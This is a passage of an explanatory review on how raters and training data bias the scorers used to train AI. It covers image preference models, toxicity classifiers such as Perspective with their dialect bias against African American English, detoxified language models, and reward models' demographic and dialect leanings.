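The paper reports that White people appeared in 43% of the preferred pictures in HPSv2's dataset and 40% of those in Pick-a-Pic, and treats this as a strong preference for White people. These shares are weak evidence of a preference without the share of all the pictures on offer that showed White people. If White people appeared in 43% of all the pictures in HPSv2's dataset, annotators who chose at random would have produced about the same figure.

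HPSv2.0 scored White people lowest of the seven groups on the team's FLUX pictures. Yet in Abdel Magid and colleagues' image audit, HPSv2 ranked White people highest, and maximising its score turned most people of other races White. The pictures may explain the contradiction, because FLUX drew each person from a prompt that named an ethnic group, so the clothes, kitchen and lighting could change along with the person. HPSv2 tends to score colourful pictures higher, and scenes with an Indian or Middle Eastern person may have been more colourful. The image audit used matched sets, which control for such differences better, though not perfectly.

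The video results on race need correcting before they can be interpreted. The paper defines a group's score as its share of the videos minus one-seventh, the share it would have if all seven groups were equally common. No group could then score below −0.143, but the published scores go as low as −0.43. They fit a calculation that counts only the groups that appeared at least once. If only two groups appeared, the equal share would be one-half. This also explains why two of the paper's tables give White people different scores after training on HPSv2.1. The scores, 0.43 and 0.60, both correspond to a 93% share if the equal share is one-half for the first and one-third for the second.

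On this reading, 89% of the people in the original generator's videos were White when the prompt didn't mention ethnicity. The share was 87% after training on HPSv2.0, 93% after HPSv2.1 and 88% after PickScore. The fall in the published score with HPSv2.0, from 0.64 to 0.37, is therefore a change of about two percentage points, though it looks larger. With 420 videos for each model, that change could easily be chance, and even the rise with HPSv2.1 is borderline.

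Black and East Asian people, the rarest groups, appeared in only about a dozen of the original generator's 420 videos. After the generator was trained on HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1, they didn't appear in any.

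## Toxicity classifiers and the people who labelled the comments

A toxicity classifier predicts how likely people are to find a comment abusive. Websites use these classifiers to moderate discussions, and developers of language models use them to filter training text, choose between candidate answers and supply a reward. Researchers have studied the raters behind these classifiers more closely than those behind the image scorers. One team had three groups of people label the same comments and trained a classifier on each group's labels, a test still missing for the image scorers.

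### Perspective and its public datasets

Perspective API is a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It gives any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It grew out of a project with the Wikimedia Foundation to find personal attacks in comments on the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss their work.

For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had crowdworkers label 115,737 Wikipedia comments. Only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments were attacks, so the researchers took two-thirds of the sample from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. The workers answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?", with separate options for attacks on the recipient, attacks on a third party and quoted attacks. The researchers had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement.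 That makes the labels more consistent, but it may favour obvious insults over abuse that people disagree about.

At least ten people labelled each comment. Workers had to answer 70% of the test questions correctly, which excluded only about the worst 2%. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Wulczyn and colleagues kept the contested comments, which HPSv3's developers would have dropped. They found that a classifier trained on the share of workers who labelled a comment an attack predicted the majority label better than one trained on the majority label itself.

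The second dataset comes from Civil Comments, a former commenting platform. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the comments appeared on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, and up to ten people labelled most of them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that Jigsaw had 1.8 million of these comments labelled "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion.

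Under this definition, raters must partly predict what other people will do. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw's instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic for either its rudeness or its likely effect, although the public definition requires both. They also cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts on social media reduced the time people spent there, so toxic text doesn't always drive people away.

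Jigsaw published the labelling questions for its public datasets, and other researchers have compared the Wikipedia raters by gender, age, education and first language. Hartmann and colleagues' statement that the annotators' demographics and the labelling procedures went undocumented is therefore too sweeping for those datasets. It is fair for the finished service, which was trained on 38 million records and covers 18 languages. The public comments from both datasets make up at most about 5% of those records.

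Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that the service will close after December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and fewer people need a separate tool for this task. The service's labels will remain in use through other classifiers.

### Two classifiers that developers can download

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Its developers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site. One competition used about 2 million Civil Comments. A developer who checks Perspective's scores against Detoxify's is therefore partly consulting the same raters twice. Detoxify's documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, warns that swearing raises the score "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

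In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built a hate-speech classifier by training RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 468,928 entries from 11 older datasets. They then paid annotators to write text that the classifier would get wrong, added this text to the training data and trained a new version. Four rounds of this produced 41,255 new entries. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, later used a version of the classifier as the reward in an example showing developers how to detoxify a language model.

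Only 20 people wrote and labelled the new entries, and two experts settled disputes. Thirteen were women, all were under 40, 12 were British and 14 had a master's or research degree. Fourteen identified as white, four as Middle Eastern and two as having more than one ethnicity. Nobody identified only as Black, although Black people were the most frequent target of the hateful entries. Eleven of the 20 had been targets of online abuse.

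A few of these people had an especially large influence on the version in Hugging Face's example, the one annotators tried to trick in the fourth round. Vidgen and colleagues had repeated the second round's entries 100 times in its training data because this gave the best results. Those copies made up about 60% of the data, and only about ten people had written the originals. When Vidgen and colleagues tested a classifier on entries from annotators whose work it had not seen, it performed substantially worse, so it had probably learned the annotators' writing habits along with their judgments.

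The small team still improved the classifier. Its accuracy on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detection, rose from 60% after the first round to 95% after the fourth. HateCheck isn't a fully independent test, though, because two of the same researchers helped write it and it probably reflects a similar idea of hate.

The classifier's definition of hate matters as much as who the annotators were. It counts only abuse aimed at a group as hate, and the instructions excluded hatred of men, white people and heterosexuals. They also gave "you are a complete joke and no-one respects you, loser" as an example of text that is not hateful. A chatbot trained on this reward would not be penalized for insulting its user, while one trained on Perspective probably would be. More varied annotators would not change this if they followed the same instructions.

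### Raters who misread the words

Raters can disagree about what a comment means, or agree on its meaning but disagree about whether it does harm. More information can settle a disagreement over meaning, but not necessarily one over harm.

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among Black Americans. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

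Sap and colleagues studied two sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They used software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its word choice and trained a classifier on each set. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. The second wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5% of the corresponding tweets as abusive.

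A scorer can be more biased than the people who labelled its training data. The classifiers flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive even though the raters had labelled those tweets inoffensive. AAE was more common among the tweets the raters had labelled offensive, and the classifiers apparently learned to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offensiveness.

The raters were probably biased too. Sap and colleagues asked new workers to judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five judgments per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for the AAE tweets.

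| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Three-quarters of the workers were white, and the tweets were the same in every condition. The drop therefore came from what workers knew or were thinking about, which suggests that better instructions can reduce the bias without changing the rater pool. Less encouragingly, the paper also mentions that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Giving workers the same information with AAE tweets that really are abusive would help distinguish the two explanations. If workers excused those too, they would be showing caution about race rather than a better understanding of the dialect.

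### Raters who disagree about harm

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examines why people rate the same text differently. In its first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The participants also completed questionnaires about their beliefs, including a standard one on racist attitudes.

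Ratings of the anti-Black posts, such as one asking why there is no white history month, correlated strongly with participants' beliefs. The higher people scored for racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts (a correlation of −0.57). People who thought hate speech does serious harm found them more racist (0.53), and conservatives found them less racist than liberals did (−0.44). The posts are in plain English, so explaining the vocabulary would not resolve the disagreement, which was about what counts as racism.

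The correlations were much weaker for the AAE posts. People who scored higher for racist beliefs found these posts slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). Racist beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings, compared with about 33% for the anti-Black posts. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. This suggests that recruiting more Black raters would not by itself stop a classifier from penalising the dialect. But the study had only five AAE posts and around 80 Black participants, so it could have missed a modest difference.

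In a second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 participants rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and people with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist. The raters' politics can therefore affect the labels even when the pool's racial mix looks balanced.

Sap and colleagues then checked whose ratings Perspective's scores resembled. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. They conclude that Perspective underestimates anti-Black posts much as people with racist beliefs do. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056) and Perspective rates toxicity, not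 racism. Its scores for posts in African American English were also closer to white raters' judgments than to Black raters', but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.07).

### One set of comments, three groups of raters

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw had three groups of Americans label the same 25,500 Civil Comments. One group identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and the control group as neither. Five people from each group labelled each comment, which produced 382,500 annotations. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither.

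On average, the groups gave similar ratings. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group. If LGBTQ raters had called 20% of comments toxic, the control group would have called 19.3% toxic. The difference between the control and African American groups was not significant. The largest gap was for threats, where the control group's odds of labelling a comment a threat were 29% lower than the African American group's.

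Groups with similar overall averages could still disagree strongly about particular comments. On a four-point scale, the African American group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ group's did for 12.5%. But averages of five ratings are noisy. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two groups of five drawn from the same pool will differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. The paper doesn't compare two random halves of the control group, so it isn't clear how much of the 12% is related to the raters' identities.

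The recruitment process may also have made the groups more alike. Everyone was between 18 and 35, and applicants had to match the researchers' answers on 75% of the screening questions. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous comments about the two identities out of the screening to avoid imposing an answer, but applicants still had to share much of the researchers' general idea of toxicity.

The team then trained a classifier on each group's labels. The table gives the chance that each classifier scores a random toxic or hateful text higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

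| Classifier | Tested on HateCheck | Tested on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the control group's labels | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| Trained on LGBTQ raters' labels | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on African American raters' labels | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The first three classifiers used the same comments and backbone, so the differences between them must come from the labels or from chance variation in training. Some individual differences make sense. For example, a comment supporting LGBT people and rejecting the idea that gay marriage is a sin scored 0.520 with the classifier trained on the control group's labels and 0.115 with the one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels. The team chose such examples for their large score differences, so they don't show how often gaps that large occur.

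This is the most direct evidence so far that raters' identity can affect a scorer, but not conclusive. Training several classifiers on random subsets of the control group's labels would show how much scores vary when the raters' identity stays the same.

The accuracy ranking of the four classifiers also depends on the test, and therefore on whose labels are treated as correct. Perspective ranks first on Civil Comments, whose labels come from the same scheme as its own training data, and last on HateCheck, which tests for hate rather than general rudeness. The LGBTQ group's classifier ranks first on HateCheck and last on Civil Comments.

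### What happens to models trained to avoid toxicity

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues used Civil Comments labels to detoxify GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in four ways. The four methods were fine-tuning it on harmless comments, steering it with a classifier's gradient as it generated text, combining its predictions with those of a smaller model, and selecting the least toxic of ten outputs. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing each word from 20 equally likely options.

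Steering with the gradient made perplexity 2.1 times as high on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans and 4.3 times as high on tweets mentioning minorities. The team tested dialect with pairs of tweets that had the same meaning. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the versions in African American English. With the smaller model's influence turned up, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but the gap grew steadily as detoxification became stronger.

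Crowdworkers also compared each method's continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with those from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations were less fluent and less relevant for AAE prompts than for other prompts, and some made no sense.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels. They argue that raters often mistake AAE for abuse, and that many of the toxic comments in the data attack minorities, so a model learns to avoid mentioning minorities. Both explanations are plausible, but the team didn't test them by correcting the labels and repeating the experiment. News comments probably contain little AAE, so fine-tuning on them could make a model worse at handling the dialect even if every label were right. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on a random sample of the same comments would show how much of the damage comes from the labels.

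Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They used Perspective to filter its training text, keeping only 22% of documents at the strictest setting. They also tried generating up to four continuations and keeping one that another classifier rated as harmless. The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of 25 outputs as toxic.

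| Method | After a toxic prompt | After a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filter on training text | 41% | 17% |
| Selection from up to four outputs | 31% | 5% |
| Filter and selection together | 8% | 1% |

The team used a separate classifier for the selection so that Perspective would not be used for both filtering and evaluation. But that classifier was trained on Civil Comments, so it and Perspective probably reflect many of the same raters' judgments and share some errors.

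Human ratings provide a better check. Welbl and colleagues had 49 annotators judge samples from each version of the model. The annotators agreed that the detoxified versions were less toxic, but they often disagreed with the high Perspective scores that remained. This is expected when a developer optimises against an imperfect scorer, because removing the real abuse leaves a larger share of false alarms among the high scores. Further detoxification then mostly removes harmless text. Welbl and colleagues found that the damage from detoxification fell disproportionately on text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

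*Quark* (2022) used Perspective directly as a reward, training the language model to produce text with low toxicity scores. The pair of sentences that Sap and colleagues tried shows how this could affect a dialect. If the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, the standard sentence gets 0.94 and the AAE version 0.05. With a weight of 0.3 on the penalty for diverging from the original model, the optimal model's odds of choosing the standard sentence over the AAE one would be about 19 times the original model's. With a weight of 0.1, they would be more than 7,000 times the original's. The scores come from a 2019 version of Perspective, but any score with this bias would shift the odds in the same direction.

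The measurements on GPT-2 and DeepMind's model are from 2021, and both models are tiny by 2026 standards. Current models are trained on far more text and may retain a dialect better under the same pressure, so the figures are weak evidence of how well today's chatbots handle AAE. The pressure may remain, since audits have also found dialect bias in the reward models that developers now use to train chatbots.

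Filtering can also affect a model before reward training. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. When the same classifier is used for both, the evaluation can't reveal what the filter wrongly removed. A model that never learned a dialect may even look safer because it never writes in that dialect.

### What the classifiers and their corrections achieved

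The first argument for toxicity classifiers is that they can process far more comments than human moderators could read. Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day in 2021. SalesTechStar reported a claim by Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, that the service was measurably reducing toxicity in online conversations. The DeepMind annotators' ratings, which are independent of Perspective, support a similar claim for language models. Hartmann and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical, acknowledge that Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, although it did poorly in absolute terms.

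Jigsaw also looked for bias in its own product and published the results. The first version gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", probably because of the choice of training comments. In Civil Comments, 28% of comments that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so a classifier can learn that the word "gay" predicts abuse even if the raters judged every comment fairly.

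To address this, Jigsaw added harmless text containing such words to the training data. Borkan and colleagues compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective on simple test sentences. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic sentence without the word scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless sentence with it.

| Word in the harmless sentence | First version | Sixth version |
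|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. The sixth version rarely made this mistake. The improvement was smaller on real comments and mostly limited to those under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most text. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no text for those groups.

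Jigsaw added training text but kept the same type of rater, and the bias fell mainly where it had added text. The choice of comments therefore probably caused much of the bias against words like "gay". The two versions may have differed in other ways, but a general improvement would not explain why only some groups benefited. Adding text would not necessarily help with AAE, because raters who mistake the dialect for abuse would also mislabel the new text.

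Retraining Perspective caused problems for researchers because Jigsaw did not give them version numbers to cite. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that rescored a collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of prompts scored as toxic fell by 49%. A language model could therefore appear to have become safer when only the scorer had changed. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it after it closes, but nobody will be able to score new text with it.

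### Classifiers that follow a written policy

Newer safety classifiers depend less on asking crowdworkers whether a comment is toxic. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that receive a written policy with each text and judge whether the text breaks it, so a developer can change the policy without collecting new labels. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and its default model name always points to the latest model, so scores can change without any action by the user. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained largely on labels that GPT-4 assigned.

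The judgments in these systems come from several groups of people. Whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harm, including whether attacks on men count as hate and whether swearing matters. The model that applies the policy brings associations from its training text and from the people who rated its answers. If another language model supplied the labels, the classifier also learns that model's interpretation of the policy and some of its raters' judgments. A team can therefore truthfully say that no crowdworker labelled its data even though its classifier depends on many crowdworkers' opinions.

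Written policies are an improvement for disagreements over harm. Raters with different politics will still disagree about whether a post on white history month is racist, but a developer can state in the policy which answer it wants, and outsiders can read the policy and object. Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers track changes to these policies no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model. That is easier to fix than an undocumented rater pool, since a developer can publish each version.

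A policy does much less to prevent misreading. It can ban insults and allow friendly swearing, but the model must still recognise that "his ass" can mean "him". Researchers could test for misreading by repeating the 2019 dialect experiment with a policy-based classifier in place of the crowdworkers, keeping the tweets and the policy fixed and stating the dialect in only half the runs. If stating the dialect lowered the scores for harmless AAE tweets but not for abusive ones, the classifier had been misreading the dialect.

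## Language reward models and the opinions and dialects they favour

A toxicity classifier detects one kind of fault, while a language reward model scores how much people would like a chatbot's whole reply. Most language reward models learn from pairs of answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, as image preference models do.

Large companies mostly keep their reward models private. Other developers can download a public one, and many choose from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The creators of those models download public datasets of other people's choices between answers.

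### Who judged the answers

Anthropic built HH-RLHF, one of the best-known datasets for training a chatbot to be helpful and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how US workers, recruited mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The workers chose the more helpful reply for one part of the data, and for the other they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

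A few workers produced most of the data, with roughly 20 accounting for about 80% of it at an early stage. Anthropic checked how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, but not their choices between responses, and kept working with a select group. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About 50 of 324 workers wrote roughly 80% of a related collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

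Of 115 general workers who answered a survey, 94 were white and 10 were Black. Of the 28 select workers who answered, 19 were white, one was Black, and none was over 54. The survey counts people rather than the choices they made, so it can't show whose judgments make up most of the dataset.

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets come from contractors hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. For *HelpSteer* (2023), they rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia used about 200 annotators for that dataset and about 1,000, all based in the US, for *HelpSteer2* (2024). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) explains that pay depended on the project, the skills required and local living costs. These details don't include the annotators' ages, politics or dialects.

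Nvidia also removed much of the disagreement. It dropped the roughly 10% of HelpSteer2 samples on which annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers more languages, collects three to five judgments per sample and averages the three that agree most. Scores of 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 would give a result that rounds to 1, and the two people who gave a 5 would have no influence. As with HPSv3, this removes both careless answers and genuine minority opinions.

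Volunteers judged the answers for OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports a survey of contributors that received 270 replies. Most respondents were men, and their levels of education varied widely. The organisers announced the survey on Discord and warn that active contributors were more likely to reply.

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains 385,000 preferences inferred from votes on comments in 18 Reddit forums, not from judgments that anyone was asked to make. As *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes, a comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than another and still got a higher score. The rule makes sense because the older comment has had longer to collect votes, but people also vote for jokes and for opinions their forum shares.

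*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared language models trained on these sources. Adding more HelpSteer3 data steadily improved the models, while training on SHP left them worse than the untrained baseline in every model family. HH-RLHF's results fell in between, even though the test questions came from the same distribution as HH-RLHF's own. SHP's answers are Reddit comments rather than chatbot replies, so the votes may not be the main reason for its poor results.

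The UltraFeedback dataset uses ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human judges. GPT-4 scored each answer's overall quality individually and rated answers four at a time on more specific qualities. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained only on these ratings predicted people's choices over 6 points more accurately, on average, than earlier open models. GPT-4 was evidently a good guide to what raters typically like, but UltraFeedback's users can't find out whose feedback shaped GPT-4's judgments.

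Developers often train reward models on mixtures of these datasets. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) covers ten models selected from RewardBench's leaderboard in January 2025, including three from the developer Skywork. Skywork's training collection of about 77,000 pairs comes partly from HelpSteer2. Unified Feedback, another popular collection of about 850,000 pairs, includes HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. A developer who downloads a reward model trained on such a mixture may therefore get the combined judgments of Scale AI's contractors, Anthropic's crowdworkers and GPT-4, with little indication of how much each contributed.

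### Comparing scores with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for the people whose opinions seven reward models most resemble. Three of the models came from OpenAssistant and one, UltraRM, from UltraFeedback's developers. The main test used 493 questions from surveys by Pew Research, a US polling organisation, with answers from people in 60 demographic groups. It had four steps:

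1. Give the reward model a question with one of the possible answers as the reply, record the score, and repeat for every answer.
2. Convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. If r_a is the score of answer a, its share is exp(r_a) / Σ_c exp(r_c), where the sum runs over all the answers.
3. Calculate the share of each demographic group that chose each answer.
4. Measure the Wasserstein distance W between the two sets of shares, which is how much share has to move, and how many places along the answer scale, to turn one into the other.

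With N possible answers, the alignment on a question is

1 − W/(N − 1)

and Elle averages it over all the questions. A perfect match gives 1.

The models' scores best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and also matched people with incomes below $30,000 well. They least matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The seven models' rankings of the groups were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less similar for ethnic groups (0.30).

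This may have a simpler explanation than the shared bias it looks like evidence of. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, step 2 produces nearly equal shares. The best-fitting group is then the one whose members are split most evenly across the answers. Suppose four answers each get 25%. A group that splits evenly has an alignment of 1. A group that splits 70, 20, 5 and 5 has an alignment of 0.65, and so does one that splits 5, 5, 20 and 70, although the two hold opposite opinions.

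People at the political extremes probably agree with one another more than most groups do, which would put them near the bottom of the ranking whatever their opinions. Comparing every group with an exactly even split would show how much of the ranking comes from this effect. Elle's significance test doesn't rule the effect out. The paper also reports the same test statistic for this dataset and for a second one, PRISM, so at least one of the two values is probably a mistake.

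Elle argues that consistent rankings of demographic groups matter because reward training depends on relative scores. But training uses the relative scores of answers, and two reward models that rank the groups in the same order can still reward different answers.

The survey format also differs greatly from ordinary use. Elle removed the option of declining to answer, and the reward models scored bare replies such as "A very good thing" to a question about the country's changing racial makeup. A chatbot would more often explain several views, and the survey scores don't show which of two such explanations would score higher.

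### Stereotypes and prompts that describe a group

Some questions do have right answers. In one example from BBQ, a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both flee after a bomb explodes, and the question is who planted it. With no other information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. In another version, the Christian has confessed, so the right answer is the Christian.

UltraRM and two other models did well on this test. Beaver, a reward model from Peking University, never gave its highest score to the answer that the culprit was unknown. When Elle removed that option, Beaver chose the stereotyped answer 60% of the time when the text showed that answer was wrong and 50% of the time when the text showed it was right.

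Elle's other test, StereoSet, offers a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and one that is irrelevant. UltraRM favoured the stereotype across all demographic groups, despite doing well on BBQ. Beaver and two of OpenAssistant's models chose each of the three about equally often. That isn't good evidence of fairness, since a model that often picks an irrelevant sentence may not understand the text.

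Elle then tried to bring the scores closer to particular groups' answers by adding a description of a group member to the prompt. One version stated a trait in the first person ("I was born as a female"), another instructed the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third presented the trait as an earlier survey answer. Most models matched the groups better without the descriptions. The changes were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. On StereoSet, the descriptions made two models favour stereotypes more and one favour them less.

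One likely reason is that the models' training data mostly compared answers to ordinary requests, which did little to train them to judge how well an answer represents a group named in the prompt. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and Elle collected most of the results in 2024, so newer models may respond better.

### Scores for African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether the dialect bias found in toxicity classifiers also appears in 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English (AAE). Ten rules changed the grammar and another ten changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

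On average, the 17 reward models identified the better answer 78% of the time in the original English and 74% of the time in the African American English (AAE) version. All of them became less accurate in AAE, 12 significantly, and the largest drop was 7 percentage points. One model scored a refusal higher when a question about a PIN was in the original English, but scored a reply that disclosed a PIN higher when the question was in AAE.

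All 17 models also gave the AAE answers lower scores overall, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in AAE, they scored a reply in mainstream English higher than the same reply in AAE.

The results differed for 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, that people had written or translated. Six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the AAE version and two showed no clear preference. Mire and colleagues say this is partly because the tweets had no prompts and don't resemble a chatbot's answers.

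The direction of translation may matter too. In the RewardBench test, software had translated mainstream English into AAE, whereas in most of the tweet pairs a person had translated original AAE text into mainstream English. Some of the reward models may therefore have been penalising awkward rewriting rather than AAE. AAE-speaking students who checked the spelling rules rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A useful control would be mainstream text with equally odd changes that don't belong to any dialect.

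Rewarding mainstream replies may not go against users' wishes. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English (AAE) rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because people could get worse answers just for writing in their own dialect.

Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the datasets used to train the reward models, and they suggest this partly explains the loss in accuracy. If they are right, the raters' race may matter little, and hiring more Black raters would not help much unless the conversations also included more AAE.

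### The best and worst possible words

Christian and colleagues gave their ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every possible one-token reply. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit. Models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000, few enough to test them all.

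One Gemma-based model scored the reply "LOVE" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The lowest-scoring replies included slurs and words for violence, but also "blacks" in the first model and "homosexuals" in the second.

To compare the models with people, the team used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. The site ranks more than 7,000 items, with 1 as the highest rank.

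| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Black people | 202.5 | 6,591 |

The website's users were volunteers who saw pictures and chose which of two items they ranked higher, so some difference is expected. But the gap for "Black people" is too large to dismiss easily. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training made the models penalise any mention of some groups, much as the first version of Perspective penalised the word "gay".

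Another of their results supports this explanation. When they searched for the Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring replies of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared among them both when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A model that had only learned to rate Jews badly should have given the word a high score for the second prompt. A chatbot trained on such scores might avoid mentioning the group even when doing so would be harmless, as GPT-2 did after detoxification.

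### The same choices on different backbones

The developer trained the "LOVE" and "freedom" models on the same preference data, so the difference could not have come from the raters. The 2025 study found only weak evidence of a general backbone effect after accounting for the models' RewardBench ranks. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect much more thoroughly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

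They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared scores for two categories of words from psychology. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. When the prompt was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt was about the worst thing.

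The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models was moderate. Both groups had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the original Gemma and Llama models, before anyone had turned them into reward models. They also compared the two directly by reversing the formula for reward training. If training turns a model with probabilities p0(x) into one with probabilities p(x), the reward must have been

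r(x) = b · log(p(x)/p0(x)) + constant

where b is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. This works for any two language models, even if nobody trained one from the other. Setting p0 to Gemma and p to Llama gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

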